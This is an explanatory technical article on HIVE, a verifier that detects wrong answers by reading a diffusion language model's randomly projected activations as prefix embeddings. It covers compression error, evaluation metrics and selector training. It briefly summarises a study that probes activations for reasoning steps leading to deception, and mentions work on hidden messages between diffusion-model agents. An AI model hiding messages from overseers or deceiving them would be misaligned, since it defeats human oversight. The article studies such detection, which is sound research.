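# Verifier language models that read another model's compressed activations through prefix embeddings

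## What does it mean for a verifier to read another model's activations?

A verifier language model judges whether another model's answer is correct. Usually it receives only the text of the question and answer. In a newer line of work, it also receives some of the activations of the target model, which are the vectors that model computed while writing the answer. A small encoder turns these vectors into artificial tokens, called prefix embeddings, and places them in front of the verifier's prompt.

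*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, April 2026), a paper from the Rochester Institute of Technology and NVIDIA, gives the most detailed example. Its system, also called HIVE, detects wrong answers to short factual questions. In one record from its data, the question is which beautiful sister of the twins Castor and Pollux was also the mother of Hermione. The target model answered "Leda (or Leta)", but the correct answer is Helen. Leda was the mother of Helen and the twins.

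### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaDA, one of HIVE's two target models, has a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Diffusion Models*). The model replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table, called its embedding, which in LLaDA is 4,096 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaDA. In each layer, attention mixes in information from other positions in the text, and another operation transforms each vector separately. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

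A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but by the upper layers its activations also depend on the question and the surrounding words. These activations also determine how strongly the model prefers one token to the alternatives. A model may put "Leda" barely or far ahead of "Helen" and print the same answer.

### How a diffusion language model writes

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). HIVE's target models are instead diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank "mask" tokens and fill it in over a series of denoising steps.

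Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text, from none to all of them, and having the model predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To answer a question, the model receives the question followed by a fully masked answer. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps the predictions to which it gives the highest probability, and masks the others again, a procedure called low-confidence remasking. Kept tokens stay fixed for the rest of the run, and only the predictions for positions that are still masked can change between steps.

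HIVE uses 32 answer positions and 32 steps for LLaDA, so this schedule fixes one more token per step. In the Castor and Pollux case, the model might fix the words "sister" and "twins" early. Its draft for the name could then switch between "Helen" and "Leda" several times before the model fixes one of them.

HIVE's other target model, Dream 7B, has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and its training started from that model's weights (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*). HIVE's verifier is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it is closely related to Dream, whereas LLaDA was trained from scratch. Both target models date from 2025. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a more recent example, an experimental model with 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active at a time. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel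 and generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip.

### What the final text leaves out

A model's final answer doesn't show the drafts that came before it, which are sometimes better. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded the complete draft that LLaDA produced at every denoising step, including the tokens it was about to mask again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final answer was correct for 68.5% of problems, but the correct answer appeared in at least one draft for 80.5%. On one problem, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64, but its final answer was 2.

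The gap of 12 points overstates what a checker could recover. A problem counts towards the higher figure if any draft was right, but a checker without the answer key doesn't know which one. When Wang and colleagues chose answers by voting across the drafts, accuracy rose by only 1.5% on average across their benchmarks. Their finding about stability is more useful for detecting errors. They grouped the drafts by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is high when the model keeps changing its answer. Runs that ended in a correct answer had lower entropy on average.

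HIVE keeps activations only from the end of the run, so their usefulness also depends on how informative the last steps are. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites work by Li and colleagues in which the correct answer could in many cases be identified halfway through. If most answers settle that early, activations from the last steps might add little information. However, *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found, in three runs, that the model's uncertainty stayed informative about eventual correctness even late in denoising.

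A detector can use this evidence without access to hidden states, because drafts and token probabilities are outputs. *DeMTS* (2026) mainly uses a grid of token uncertainties, with one entry for each answer position at each denoising step. *TRE* (2026) proposes a detector for diffusion models that needs no training, and argues that detectors designed for left-to-right generation may transfer poorly because they ignore how the whole sequence changes over time. Activations contain at least as much information as the token probabilities, since the model computes those probabilities from its last layer, but it is harder to determine whether a verifier can extract any extra information.

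### Three ways to check "Leda"

A verifier that reads only text has to rely on its own knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a language model to rate a solution on a scale of up to 20 levels. It averages over all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking the single rating the model prints. This produces a fine-grained score without additional training. Such a verifier could reject "Leda" if it knows the myth. It might also notice the stray "(or Leta)" in the answer, which looks like hesitation. It will struggle when it lacks the same fact that the target model lacked.

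A probe is a small classifier that reads one or more of the target model's activation vectors instead of the text of its answer. It returns a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the answer is wrong. During training it learns which activation patterns tend to accompany errors, so it needs no knowledge of Greek mythology and takes little compute to run. It could flag "Leda" if the target model was uncertain about the name. But it cannot look up Hermione's mother, and a mistake that the target model makes with full confidence may leave little sign of error in the activations.

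HIVE combines the two by giving its verifier the question and answer as text, so it can apply what it knows about Helen, along with vectors that may show how confident the target model was. Activation oracles use a related interface for a broader purpose. They are language models fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

### HIVE's pipeline

Zhao and colleagues call their task hallucination detection, but they count any incorrect or unverifiable answer as a hallucination, so "wrong answer" is the plainer term. The system processes each question in five stages.

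1. Capture: HIVE records the target model's activations during the last eight denoising steps, at every layer, for the last token position and for up to 16 positions whose token has changed since the previous step.
2. Compress: a random projection, which multiplies by a fixed random matrix and roughly preserves the angles between vectors, shortens each activation to 64 numbers, and HIVE joins the last-position vector to the average of the changed-position vectors to form one evidence unit of 128 numbers per step and layer.
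3. Select: a small network, the selector, scores all the evidence units and keeps the 16 highest.
4. Encode as prefix: an encoder converts each of the 16 units into a vector of the same length as the verifier's own embeddings and places the 16 vectors before the prompt, a technique adapted from prefix tuning, which steers a language model with trained vectors in place of words.
5. Judge: the verifier processes the prefix, the question and the answer, and writes a verdict, and HIVE converts the logits behind that verdict into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be wrong.

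For 32 answer positions, 32 layers and 32 steps, LLaDA computes 32,768 activations, or about 134 million numbers, but the 16 evidence units that reach the encoder contain only 2,048 numbers. A "changed" position is one that the model has just filled in, because under low-confidence remasking a kept token never changes again. HIVE does not track drafts in which "Helen" might have appeared and then disappeared. The verifier would have to find any trace of such a switch in the activations.

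In the Castor and Pollux record, the verifier's prompt contains the question, the answer "Leda (or Leta)" and a list of the step and layer numbers of the 16 chosen units, beginning with layer 27 at two different steps. The prompt does not contain the name "Helen". The verifier should learn to output the verdict 0, HIVE's code for a wrong answer, with "factual error" as the type. The record illustrates the format well, but it is weak evidence for the method, because a verifier that had learned the myth in training could reach the same verdict without the prefix.

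### AUROC and AUPRC

Turning a score between 0 and 1 into a decision requires choosing a threshold. To avoid depending on that choice, Zhao and colleagues mainly report two measures of how well the scores rank wrong answers above correct ones. As an example, the table ranks five answers, three of them wrong, from most to least suspicious. It starts with a correct answer at the top and moves that answer down one place at a time.

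| Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| wrong, correct, wrong, wrong, correct | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, correct | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, correct, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Three wrong and two correct answers make six pairs of a wrong answer with a correct one. Suppose "Leda" is the wrong answer in fourth place in the third row. It scores below one correct answer, and the other five pairs are in order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

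AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Go down the list, stop at each wrong answer, and note what share of the answers so far are wrong. In the third row the values are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. (For a short list, this average serves as the area.)

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures into matching formulas. Let t be the score of a wrong answer and FPR(t) the share of correct answers that score above it. Then, averaging over all wrong answers:

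AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of correct answers) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all answers scoring at least t]

The extra division makes errors near the top of the ranking count for more. In the table, AUROC rises by 0.17 each time the correct answer moves, while the gains in AUPRC shrink from 0.17 to 0.11 to 0.08. AUPRC therefore suits a user who can follow up only the most suspicious answers. McDermott and colleagues reject the common belief that AUPRC is generally better when one class is much larger than the other.

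In checking answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, with Dream as the target model, a probe on the selected activations reached an AUROC of 84.77%, a verifier fine-tuned on text alone reached 88.54%, and full HIVE reached 92.36%.

AUPRC figures need more care than AUROC figures because a random score's AUPRC depends on the data. Its AUROC is always 0.5, but *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that its AUPRC equals the share of positive cases. That paper focuses on data in which positives are rare; with one positive to ten negatives, a random score's AUPRC is 0.09. In HIVE's data the positives are the wrong answers, which make up between 61.40% and 82.84% of all answers, depending on the target model and the benchmark. One of the HIVE paper's baselines is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the target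 model's words are under its own predictions. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, perplexity had an AUROC of 50.42, barely above the 50 expected from a random score, and its AUPRC of 64.29 was almost equal to the share of wrong answers, 64.26%.

The same correction reverses the order of two of HIVE's own results. Its AUPRC was 96.95 for LLaDA on NQOpenLike, a collection of open-ended questions, and 95.37 for Dream on TriviaQA. The floors were 82.84 and 61.40, so HIVE covered 82% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score on NQOpenLike and 88% on TriviaQA. AUROC was also higher on TriviaQA, at 92.36 compared with 85.71 on NQOpenLike.

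## How are the activations compressed, and what is lost?

The random projection is the hardest to judge of the steps HIVE uses to shrink the target model's activations. It mixes thousands of numbers by a random rule, and Zhao and colleagues do not test how much information this loses.

### Which activations HIVE records

A diffusion language model reprocesses the whole sequence at every denoising step, producing new activations at every position. HIVE keeps activations from only the last eight steps. For each of these steps, it keeps the activations from every layer (28 in Dream) at the last position and at up to 16 positions that have just changed.

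HIVE finds the changed positions by comparing the current step's input with the previous step's. If the target model fills in "Leda" at one step, the next step's input contains "Leda" in place of a mask, and HIVE records the activations at that position then, when the model is processing a name it has already written. The activations that produced the name came one step earlier, while the position was still masked and "Helen" was still possible. HIVE doesn't record those unless the name fills the last position.

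Tokens the model fills in at the final step never enter another step, so HIVE cannot record them as changed. In LLaDA, low-confidence remasking leaves these tokens until the end, and they may be the ones the model was least sure about.

In an autoregressive model, the last position is a natural place for a summary because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. *Reviser* (2026) describes Dream as using full attention, which lets every position draw on every other. The last position therefore has less of an advantage in Dream, and after a short answer it may contain only an end-of-text marker.

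The limit of 16 changed positions rarely matters. HIVE gives Dream 64 steps to fill at most 32 positions, an average of at most half a position per step. *Reviser* reports that Dream's own evaluations use one step per new token. HIVE will therefore usually record one or two positions per step.

### How OPORP shortens a vector

Each of Dream's activations contains 3,584 numbers, as in Qwen2.5-7B, whose configuration Ye and colleagues adopted. Zhao and colleagues reduce these to 64 with what they call "OPORP-style random projection". The name stands for "one permutation + one random projection". Li and Li (2023), in *OPORP*, designed the method for applications such as search, which store and compare very large numbers of vectors. It works as follows:

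1. Shuffle the coordinates into a random order, using the same order for every vector.
2. Multiply each coordinate by a random +1 or −1, using the same signs for every vector.
3. Cut the list into 64 bins of equal length and add up the numbers in each bin. A bin holds 56 numbers for Dream and 64 for LLaDA.
4. To estimate cosines, divide the 64 sums by their overall length, so that the new vector has length 1.

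For example, the eight shuffled numbers 3, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 can be reduced to two by applying the signs +, −, +, +, −, +, −, + and summing each bin of four. The first bin gives 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the second gives −1 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the compressed vector is (4, 2).

The method preserves similarity because it applies the same shuffle and random signs to both vectors. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The inner product of the compressed vectors includes each of these products unchanged, because the coordinate's random sign is multiplied by itself, which gives +1. It also includes products of different coordinates that share a bin, but these have random signs, so they cancel on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and its error comes from the products that don't fully cancel.

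HIVE's code may not follow these steps exactly. One version of the paper describes a separate matrix for each layer, made by drawing Gaussian random numbers, orthogonalising them and scaling by √(d/r), where d is the original length and r is 64. This matrix doesn't sort inputs into bins, so every output number depends on all 3,584 inputs. Li and Li warn against using Gaussian values in OPORP, but say that in an ordinary dense projection it makes no essential difference whether the values are Gaussian or random signs. At HIVE's dimensions the two constructions have almost the same typical error, so the formulas below approximate both well.

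Each layer's activations go through a separate, unrelated matrix, so compression roughly preserves angles between vectors from the same layer but not between vectors from different layers. Two vectors from layer 27 keep roughly the same angle even if they come from different steps, positions or answers. If layers 26 and 27 represent uncertainty along the same direction, that direction becomes two different patterns in the compressed vectors, and the networks that read the evidence have to learn each pattern separately.

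### How large the errors are

Random projection rests on a result published by Johnson and Lindenstrauss in 1984. They showed that a set of n points can be moved into far fewer dimensions with every pairwise distance nearly intact. The number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of n and does not depend on the original length of the vectors. In a standard version of the result, it is enough to have

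k ≥ 4 ln(n) ÷ (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions to keep every squared distance within a fraction ε of its true value. HIVE's data for Dream on TriviaQA contains 69,862 answers. With one vector per answer and a loose tolerance of 50%, the formula asks for about 535 dimensions. At 64 dimensions, it covers a set of only three points.

HIVE is therefore far outside the guarantee, but the guarantee concerns the worst pair in the set, and most pairs do much better. Li and Li calculate the typical error. Let u and v be two vectors of length 1 with cosine ρ, D their original number of dimensions and k the compressed number. Let s be the average fourth power of the random multipliers, which is 1 for random signs and 3 for Gaussian values. Without the final normalising step, the variance of the estimated cosine is

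(s − 1)B + (1/k) × (1 + ρ² − 2B) × (D − k)/(D − 1), where B = Σ uᵢ²vᵢ².

With normalisation, and for large k, it is approximately

(s − 1)A + (1/k) × [(1 − ρ²)² − 2A] × (D − k)/(D − 1), where A = Σ [uᵢvᵢ − ρ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)/2]².

The first term in each formula does not shrink as k grows, so Li and Li insist on random signs, which make s = 1 and remove the term. A and B are small unless a few coordinates dominate the vectors, and ignoring them when s = 1 can only overstate the error. The factor (D − k)/(D − 1) reduces the variance by about a quarter when compression leaves a vector with a quarter as many coordinates. Dream's vectors shrink 56-fold, so the factor is 0.98 and reduces the variance by only about 2%.

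The table gives the resulting standard deviation of the estimated cosine for Dream, with D = 3,584 and k = 64.

| True cosine | Typical error, not normalised | Typical error, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Two unrelated activations, with a true cosine of 0, could easily appear to have a cosine of 0.12 or −0.12. For similar vectors, the error depends heavily on normalisation, because the projection stretches or shrinks both by nearly the same amount, and normalising removes that shared error. The projection preserves the difference between two vectors reasonably well in either case. Li and Li's formula for distances implies a typical error of about 18% in the squared distance, or 9% in the distance itself, however close the two vectors are.

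Li and Li observe that 100 to 500 dimensions are typically enough for standard dense projections, depending on the application. They also mention 64 as a convenient choice for vectors of 256 or 1,024 numbers, but HIVE's original vectors are several times longer.

Zhao and colleagues mention normalising vectors for several of the baselines but not for HIVE, so HIVE probably leaves its vectors unnormalised. The scaling by √(d/r) is not normalisation, because it multiplies every vector by the same constant to make the lengths right on average. Leaving out normalisation has one advantage, because an activation's length might carry information about an error. HIVE's networks read the 64 numbers directly instead of estimating a cosine, so the larger errors in the table's middle column may do little harm.

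### From preserved angles to detected errors

Compression can preserve most angles approximately and still lose much of the difference between wrong and correct answers that a detector relies on. Suppose wrong answers shift Dream's activations by three standard deviations along one direction, and activations also vary for unrelated reasons by one standard deviation in each of the 3,584 directions. If this variation is normally distributed, a classifier that reads the full vectors reaches an AUROC of 0.98. A random projection to 64 dimensions keeps, on average, 1/56 of the squared length of the shift, while the unrelated variation in each remaining dimension is as large as before. The separation falls by a factor of √56, from 3 standard deviations to 0.4, and the best possible AUROC falls to 0.61.

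If the activations instead vary in only 50 directions, including the one that marks errors, 64 random measurements would almost certainly preserve everything, and a trained classifier could undo the mixing. Real activations probably lie between these cases, so the loss depends on how many directions they use substantially. The probe on HIVE's selected units reached an AUROC of 84.77% for Dream on TriviaQA, which rules out anything close to the first case but doesn't show how much higher the AUROC would be with longer vectors.

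### The evidence unit and its two halves

The first half of each evidence unit is the projected last-position vector, and the second half is the average of the changed-position vectors. If no position changed, the second half is 64 zeros.

The average does not record which vector came from which position. If "Leda" were one of 16 tokens that changed together, its vector would contribute only a sixteenth of the average, mixed with the vectors for words such as "sister" and "mythology". When only one position changes, which should be the usual case under HIVE's slow schedules, the average is that position's vector, so averaging loses nothing. The unit still doesn't contain the position's number, so the verifier gets no direct information about whether the vector belongs to the name or to a comma.

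Zhao and colleagues tested each half alone, with Dream on TriviaQA.

| Evidence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 92.36 | 95.37 |
| Last position only | 90.48 | 93.36 |
| Changed positions only | 89.93 | 92.85 |

The text-only verifier has an AUROC of 88.54. Adding the full evidence raises this by 3.82 points, while adding only the last position raises it by 1.94 and only the changed positions by 1.39. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two halves are complementary, which fits the figures, since neither half alone comes close to the result for both.

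Part of the drop may also come from the smaller size of each unit, since removing one half cuts it from 128 numbers to 64. A last-position vector projected to 128 numbers might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the ablation doesn't include that control. The drops of around two points are too large to blame on the choice of test questions, because sampling error in a test set of 13,973 answers is only about a quarter of a point. However, the paper reports single training runs, and the gap of 0.55 points between the two halves is too small to show which matters more.

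### How much smaller the data becomes

The next table shows how many numbers remain for one Dream answer after each reduction, assuming the maximum of 17 positions. The last column gives the storage needed for all 69,862 TriviaQA answers at two bytes per number, since HIVE stores its vectors in a 16-bit format.

| Stage | Numbers per answer | All TriviaQA answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations (8 steps × 28 layers × 17 positions × 3,584) | 13,647,872 | 1.91 TB |
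| After projection to 64 numbers | 243,712 | 34.1 GB |
| After averaging into evidence units | 28,672 | 4.0 GB |
| After selection of 16 units | 2,048 | 286 MB |

Projection (56-fold), averaging (8.5-fold) and selection (14-fold) together reduce the data 6,664-fold. The 16-bit format introduces a rounding error of at most about 0.05% for numbers of ordinary size, which is negligible compared with the error from projection.

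The first row gives the maximum. If only one position changes besides the last, a step has two vectors per layer, and the raw total is about 1.6 million numbers. HIVE's files still take up the full 34.1 GB because they reserve 17 slots for every step and layer and fill the unused ones with zeros.

Much of that space is unnecessary. Projection is linear, so averaging vectors before projecting them gives the same result as averaging them afterwards. HIVE could therefore average first and store only the evidence units, which would take 4.0 GB. Averaging first would also make it practical to store full-length vectors. Without any projection, the last-position vectors and changed-position averages for all of Dream's TriviaQA answers would take 224 GB, which is much more than the projected versions need but would still fit on a single ordinary drive.

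### Random projection, PCA and learned encoders

Random projection is one of several ways to shorten an activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a sample of activations varies most and keeps only each activation's components along those directions. A learned encoder is a small neural network trained to compress activations for a particular task.

| Method | What it preserves | Data it needs | Effect on a rare but important direction |
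|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | Distances and angles, approximately | None | Keeps a weak trace, mixed with everything else |
| PCA | The directions of greatest variation | A sample of activations, without labels | Can remove it completely |
| Learned encoder | Whatever helps with the training task | Activations and a training signal, often labels | Can amplify it if training includes enough cases, or ignore it |

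PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it can discard a rare signal of error. For example, activations along one direction might be usually 0 but 10 in one answer out of a thousand, perhaps when the model confuses a mother with her daughter. The variance along that direction is about 10² × 0.001, or 0.1. A direction along which activations differ from their mean by 1 in every answer has a variance of 1, so PCA ranks it higher even if it has no connection with errors. If at least 64 directions vary that much, a 64-component PCA drops the rare one entirely, and no classifier trained on the compressed activations can recover it.

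A random projection keeps about the same share of the rare direction as of any other, but the rest of the activation interferes with estimates of it. If the rest has a length of 40, it adds a typical error of 40/√64 = 5 to the estimate, and a jump of 10 remains visible. If the rest has a length of 160, the error is 20 and hides the jump. A trained classifier can reduce this interference by learning which combinations of the 64 numbers are noisy, but it needs examples of the rare case to do so.

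In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) compare raw activations with PCA-reduced ones, but not with random projections. They looked for sentences in a model's reasoning after which the probability of a deceptive outcome jumps by more than 30 percentage points. To estimate that probability, they stopped the reasoning at a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations. They then used classifiers to detect these sentences from the final-layer activation at the last token so far. They trained the classifiers on four simulated settings, such as a bluffing card game and a used-car sale, and tested them on a fifth.

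| Model | AUROC, raw activation | AUROC, PCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 65.3 | 65.7 |

Merrill and Srivastava tried 64, 128 and 256 PCA components and found that 128 worked best. They give only one PCA result per model, so the loss specifically from going down to 64 isn't known. They suggest that PCA weakens "sparse or extreme directions" that carry the signal.

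The evidence for that explanation is weak. Repeating the comparison for jumps towards honesty, and again with classifiers trained on a single setting, gives 16 comparisons. Raw activations did better in 10 of them, with an average lead of about one point, and the standard errors are mostly between one and three points. The classifier, XGBoost, also builds decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time, so PCA's rotation of the coordinates can change its performance even when no information is lost. The results suggest that compression to 128 numbers can have little effect on classifier performance, at least when the compression is fitted to the data and the signal is modest to begin with.

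A learned encoder could in principle do better than PCA or random projection, because it can learn to keep the information the verifier needs. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained one for communication between agents running on Dream. The encoder consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, plus normalisation, and a similar network turns its output into a prefix. Each of the two training stages took 1,000 steps with batches of 128 examples. Training and evaluating the controlled version took 2.5 hours in total on one H100 GPU. Other learned encoders, such as those with sparse concept bottlenecks, pass only a few named or nameable features at a time.

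HIVE trains networks on its evidence only after the projection, so they can't recover a distinction that the 64 numbers no longer contain. Replacing the random matrix with a trained one would add 229,376 weights per layer of Dream, or 6.4 million in total, which is small compared with the verifier's seven billion. But a trained matrix adapts to its training questions and to the errors in their labels. A random matrix avoids this overfitting, and the same stored vectors can be reused with different labels.

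### How much HIVE loses

Zhao and colleagues report results only for 64 dimensions. Their ablations remove the prefix, change the selection and drop half of each evidence unit, but all of them start from vectors that have already been projected. These experiments therefore don't measure the loss from compression in HIVE.

CCS, a small probe used as one of the paper's baselines, takes the target model's activations averaged over every token of the answer, and the paper mentions no random projection for it. On TriviaQA with Dream, it reached an AUROC of 88.75, compared with 84.77 for the probe on HIVE's selected evidence. Compression could account for some of that gap, but so could the choice of positions, since HIVE's probe uses only the last position and those that changed in the final steps. The two probes also differ in design and training.

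A direct test would vary only the number of dimensions, for example 64, 256, 1,024 and the full 3,584. The averaged full-length vectors for TriviaQA fit into 224 GB, so storage is not an obstacle. If accuracy hardly changed, 64 dimensions would be enough for this task. If accuracy clearly rose with more dimensions, HIVE's current results would understate what can be learned about Dream's errors from its activations.

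## How much evidence should the verifier receive, and who chooses it?

Compression leaves 224 evidence units for each Dream answer, one for each of 28 layers at each of 8 steps, and 256 for each LLaDA answer. HIVE passes 16 of each answer's units to the verifier. This evidence budget, K, is the same for every answer, but the selector chooses the units separately for each one.

### Why HIVE sets a budget

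Zhao and colleagues consider the full set of 224 vectors too large to pass to the verifier directly. The vectors alone would fit, since each occupies one position and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can read inputs of many thousands of tokens. HIVE's text format is more restrictive because the prompt lists the chosen steps and layers, and the verifier has to copy that list into its output. Each step and layer pair takes at least five tokens, so listing all 224 would take more than 1,100, but HIVE allows only 1,024 tokens for the input and 256 for the output.

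A small budget may also help accuracy. If only a few units contain signs of an error, the others give the verifier more irrelevant numbers to overfit. Zhao and colleagues assume this and find that the selector mostly chooses units from a small subset of steps and layers. That pattern doesn't prove that the other units are uninformative. If the units from layers 20 to 27 were all equally useful, a slight preference for layer 27 would still put its units at the top of every ranking.

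### How the selector scores a unit

For each unit, the selector joins three vectors: the unit's own 128 numbers, 16 numbers that represent its step and 16 that represent its layer. The selector learns the step and layer vectors, called embeddings, during training. A network with 128 hidden units then converts the 160 numbers into a single score. (The main text of the HIVE paper describes a variant that adds the embeddings to a transformed version of the unit.)

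Every unit goes through the same scoring network, and the layer embedding lets the network account for the different random matrix used for each layer. Removing this embedding lowered AUROC for Dream on TriviaQA from 92.36 to 91.43, while removing the step embedding instead lowered it to 90.93. The layer embedding makes less difference than expected, perhaps because the network can partly recognise a layer from the unit itself. For example, activations tend to have larger norms in later layers.

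The selector scores each unit without comparing it with the others, so it cannot avoid duplicates. If the two layer-27 units at the top of the Castor and Pollux list contain nearly the same information, the second one wastes a place.

### From scores to a choice

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of unit i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is its score, the sum runs over all units, and τ is the temperature, which HIVE sets to 1. The selector keeps the K units with the highest probabilities and rescales these so that they add up to 1 again. Suppose there are only four units, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and K is 2.

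| Score | Probability | Kept? | Renormalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | Yes | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.237 | Yes | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.087 | No | 0 |
| −1 | 0.032 | No | 0 |

The two highest probabilities add up to 0.881, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. A lower temperature makes the weights more unequal. They would be 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 0.5, and 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 2. The temperature never changes which units have the highest scores.

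### Training through a hard choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. A hard choice of K units blocks this process for the units it leaves out. If the third score in the example rises from 0 to 0.1, the selector still keeps the first two units and the output stays the same, so training would get no signal that the third unit might have been more useful than the second.

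HIVE gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which makes the hard choice when computing the output but pretends that the choice was soft when computing the gradient. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives the formula for a similar task, choosing a fixed number of a model's attention heads:

mask = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s).

Here s is a soft score between 0 and 1, and hard(s) is 1 for the K highest scores and 0 for the rest. The function stopgrad returns its input unchanged, but training treats the result as a constant. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and leave a mask of exact zeros and ones. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a gradient, so training adjusts the soft score as if it were the mask.

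HIVE combines its hard mask with the softmax probabilities on the same principle. The third unit in the example has a mask of 0 + 0.087 − 0.087 = 0, so it contributes nothing to the output. But increasing its score from 0 to 0.1 would raise its probability from 0.087 to 0.095, and the backward pass can use this change. If more weight on that unit would have reduced the error, training raises its score. Once the score passes 1, the unit replaces the second unit.

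The gradient is an approximation. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that the straight-through estimator is biased because it replaces the derivative of a discrete choice with the identity matrix. The estimator approximates the effect of slightly increasing a unit's weight, but the selector can only swap one whole unit for another. The introspection study lowers its temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 during training to bring the soft scores closer to the hard choice. HIVE's default configuration uses a single temperature of 1.

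### What the selector learns to look for

HIVE's data labels whether each answer is wrong, but not which evidence units are informative. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the selector together with an auxiliary probe. The selector computes a weighted sum of the chosen units, including their step and layer embeddings. In the example, the sum is 0.731 times the first unit plus 0.269 times the second. The probe, a network with 512 hidden units, predicts from this vector whether the answer is wrong, and both networks learn from the gradient of its error. Once the selector is trained, Zhao and colleagues train the verifier on the units the selector chooses.

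The selector therefore learns what helps the probe, which may differ from what helps the verifier. For example, a unit that shows Dream was answering about an obscure subject could help the probe a great deal, because the probe cannot read the question, but it might add little for the verifier, which can. The probe also reads a single weighted average, while the verifier receives 16 separate vectors.

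During training, HIVE also adds a small penalty to the probe's loss, equal to 0.001 times the entropy of the weights, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ. Entropy is low when a few units have most of the weight, so minimising the penalty favours concentrated weights. In the example, the entropy is 0.58, compared with a maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, for two equal weights. Zhao and colleagues say that the penalty stabilises the selection. Its effect is probably slight, because it can't exceed 0.0028 for 16 units, while a probe that gave every Dream answer on TriviaQA the same 61.40% probability of being wrong would have a loss of 0.67.

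If the selector gives nearly all the weight to three units, the other 13 hardly affect the probe, and training does little to improve their ranking. HIVE still fills all 16 places, so the verifier may receive 13 poorly chosen units.

### Other ways to choose 16 units

Zhao and colleagues compare the learned selector with three alternatives, using Dream on TriviaQA and the same budget of 16. The first applies the selector's scores only to the 28 units from the final step. The second spreads the budget evenly over the eight steps and chooses layers by a fixed rule. The third picks units at random. The table also includes the text-only verifier.

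| Evidence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection | 92.36 | 95.37 |
| Final step only | 89.17 | 93.39 |
| Uniform over steps | 88.34 | 93.22 |
| Random | 85.85 | 90.44 |
| None (text-only verifier) | 88.54 | 91.75 |

For LLaDA on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, random selection lowered AUROC from 90.94 to 84.86, below the text-only verifier's 89.21. In both settings, random evidence was worse than no evidence.

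Random selection probably scored low because the verifier was unprepared for these inputs. A lack of information in the random units would not be enough to explain the score, because a verifier trained on useless evidence could learn to ignore it and do about as well as one that reads only text. In the LLaDA test, Zhao and colleagues kept the trained verifier unchanged and replaced only its evidence. They do not say whether they retrained the verifier for the Dream comparisons, but the low score for random selection suggests that they did not. A random draw of 16 from Dream's 224 units contains, on average, only 1.1 of the 16 that the selector would have chosen, so a verifier that was not retrained would face combinations of steps and layers very different from those in its training.

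Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the original drop therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with such images, and the rest from lost information. The split could be quite different for HIVE, but without retraining, the drops of about six points can't be used to measure how much better the selected units are.

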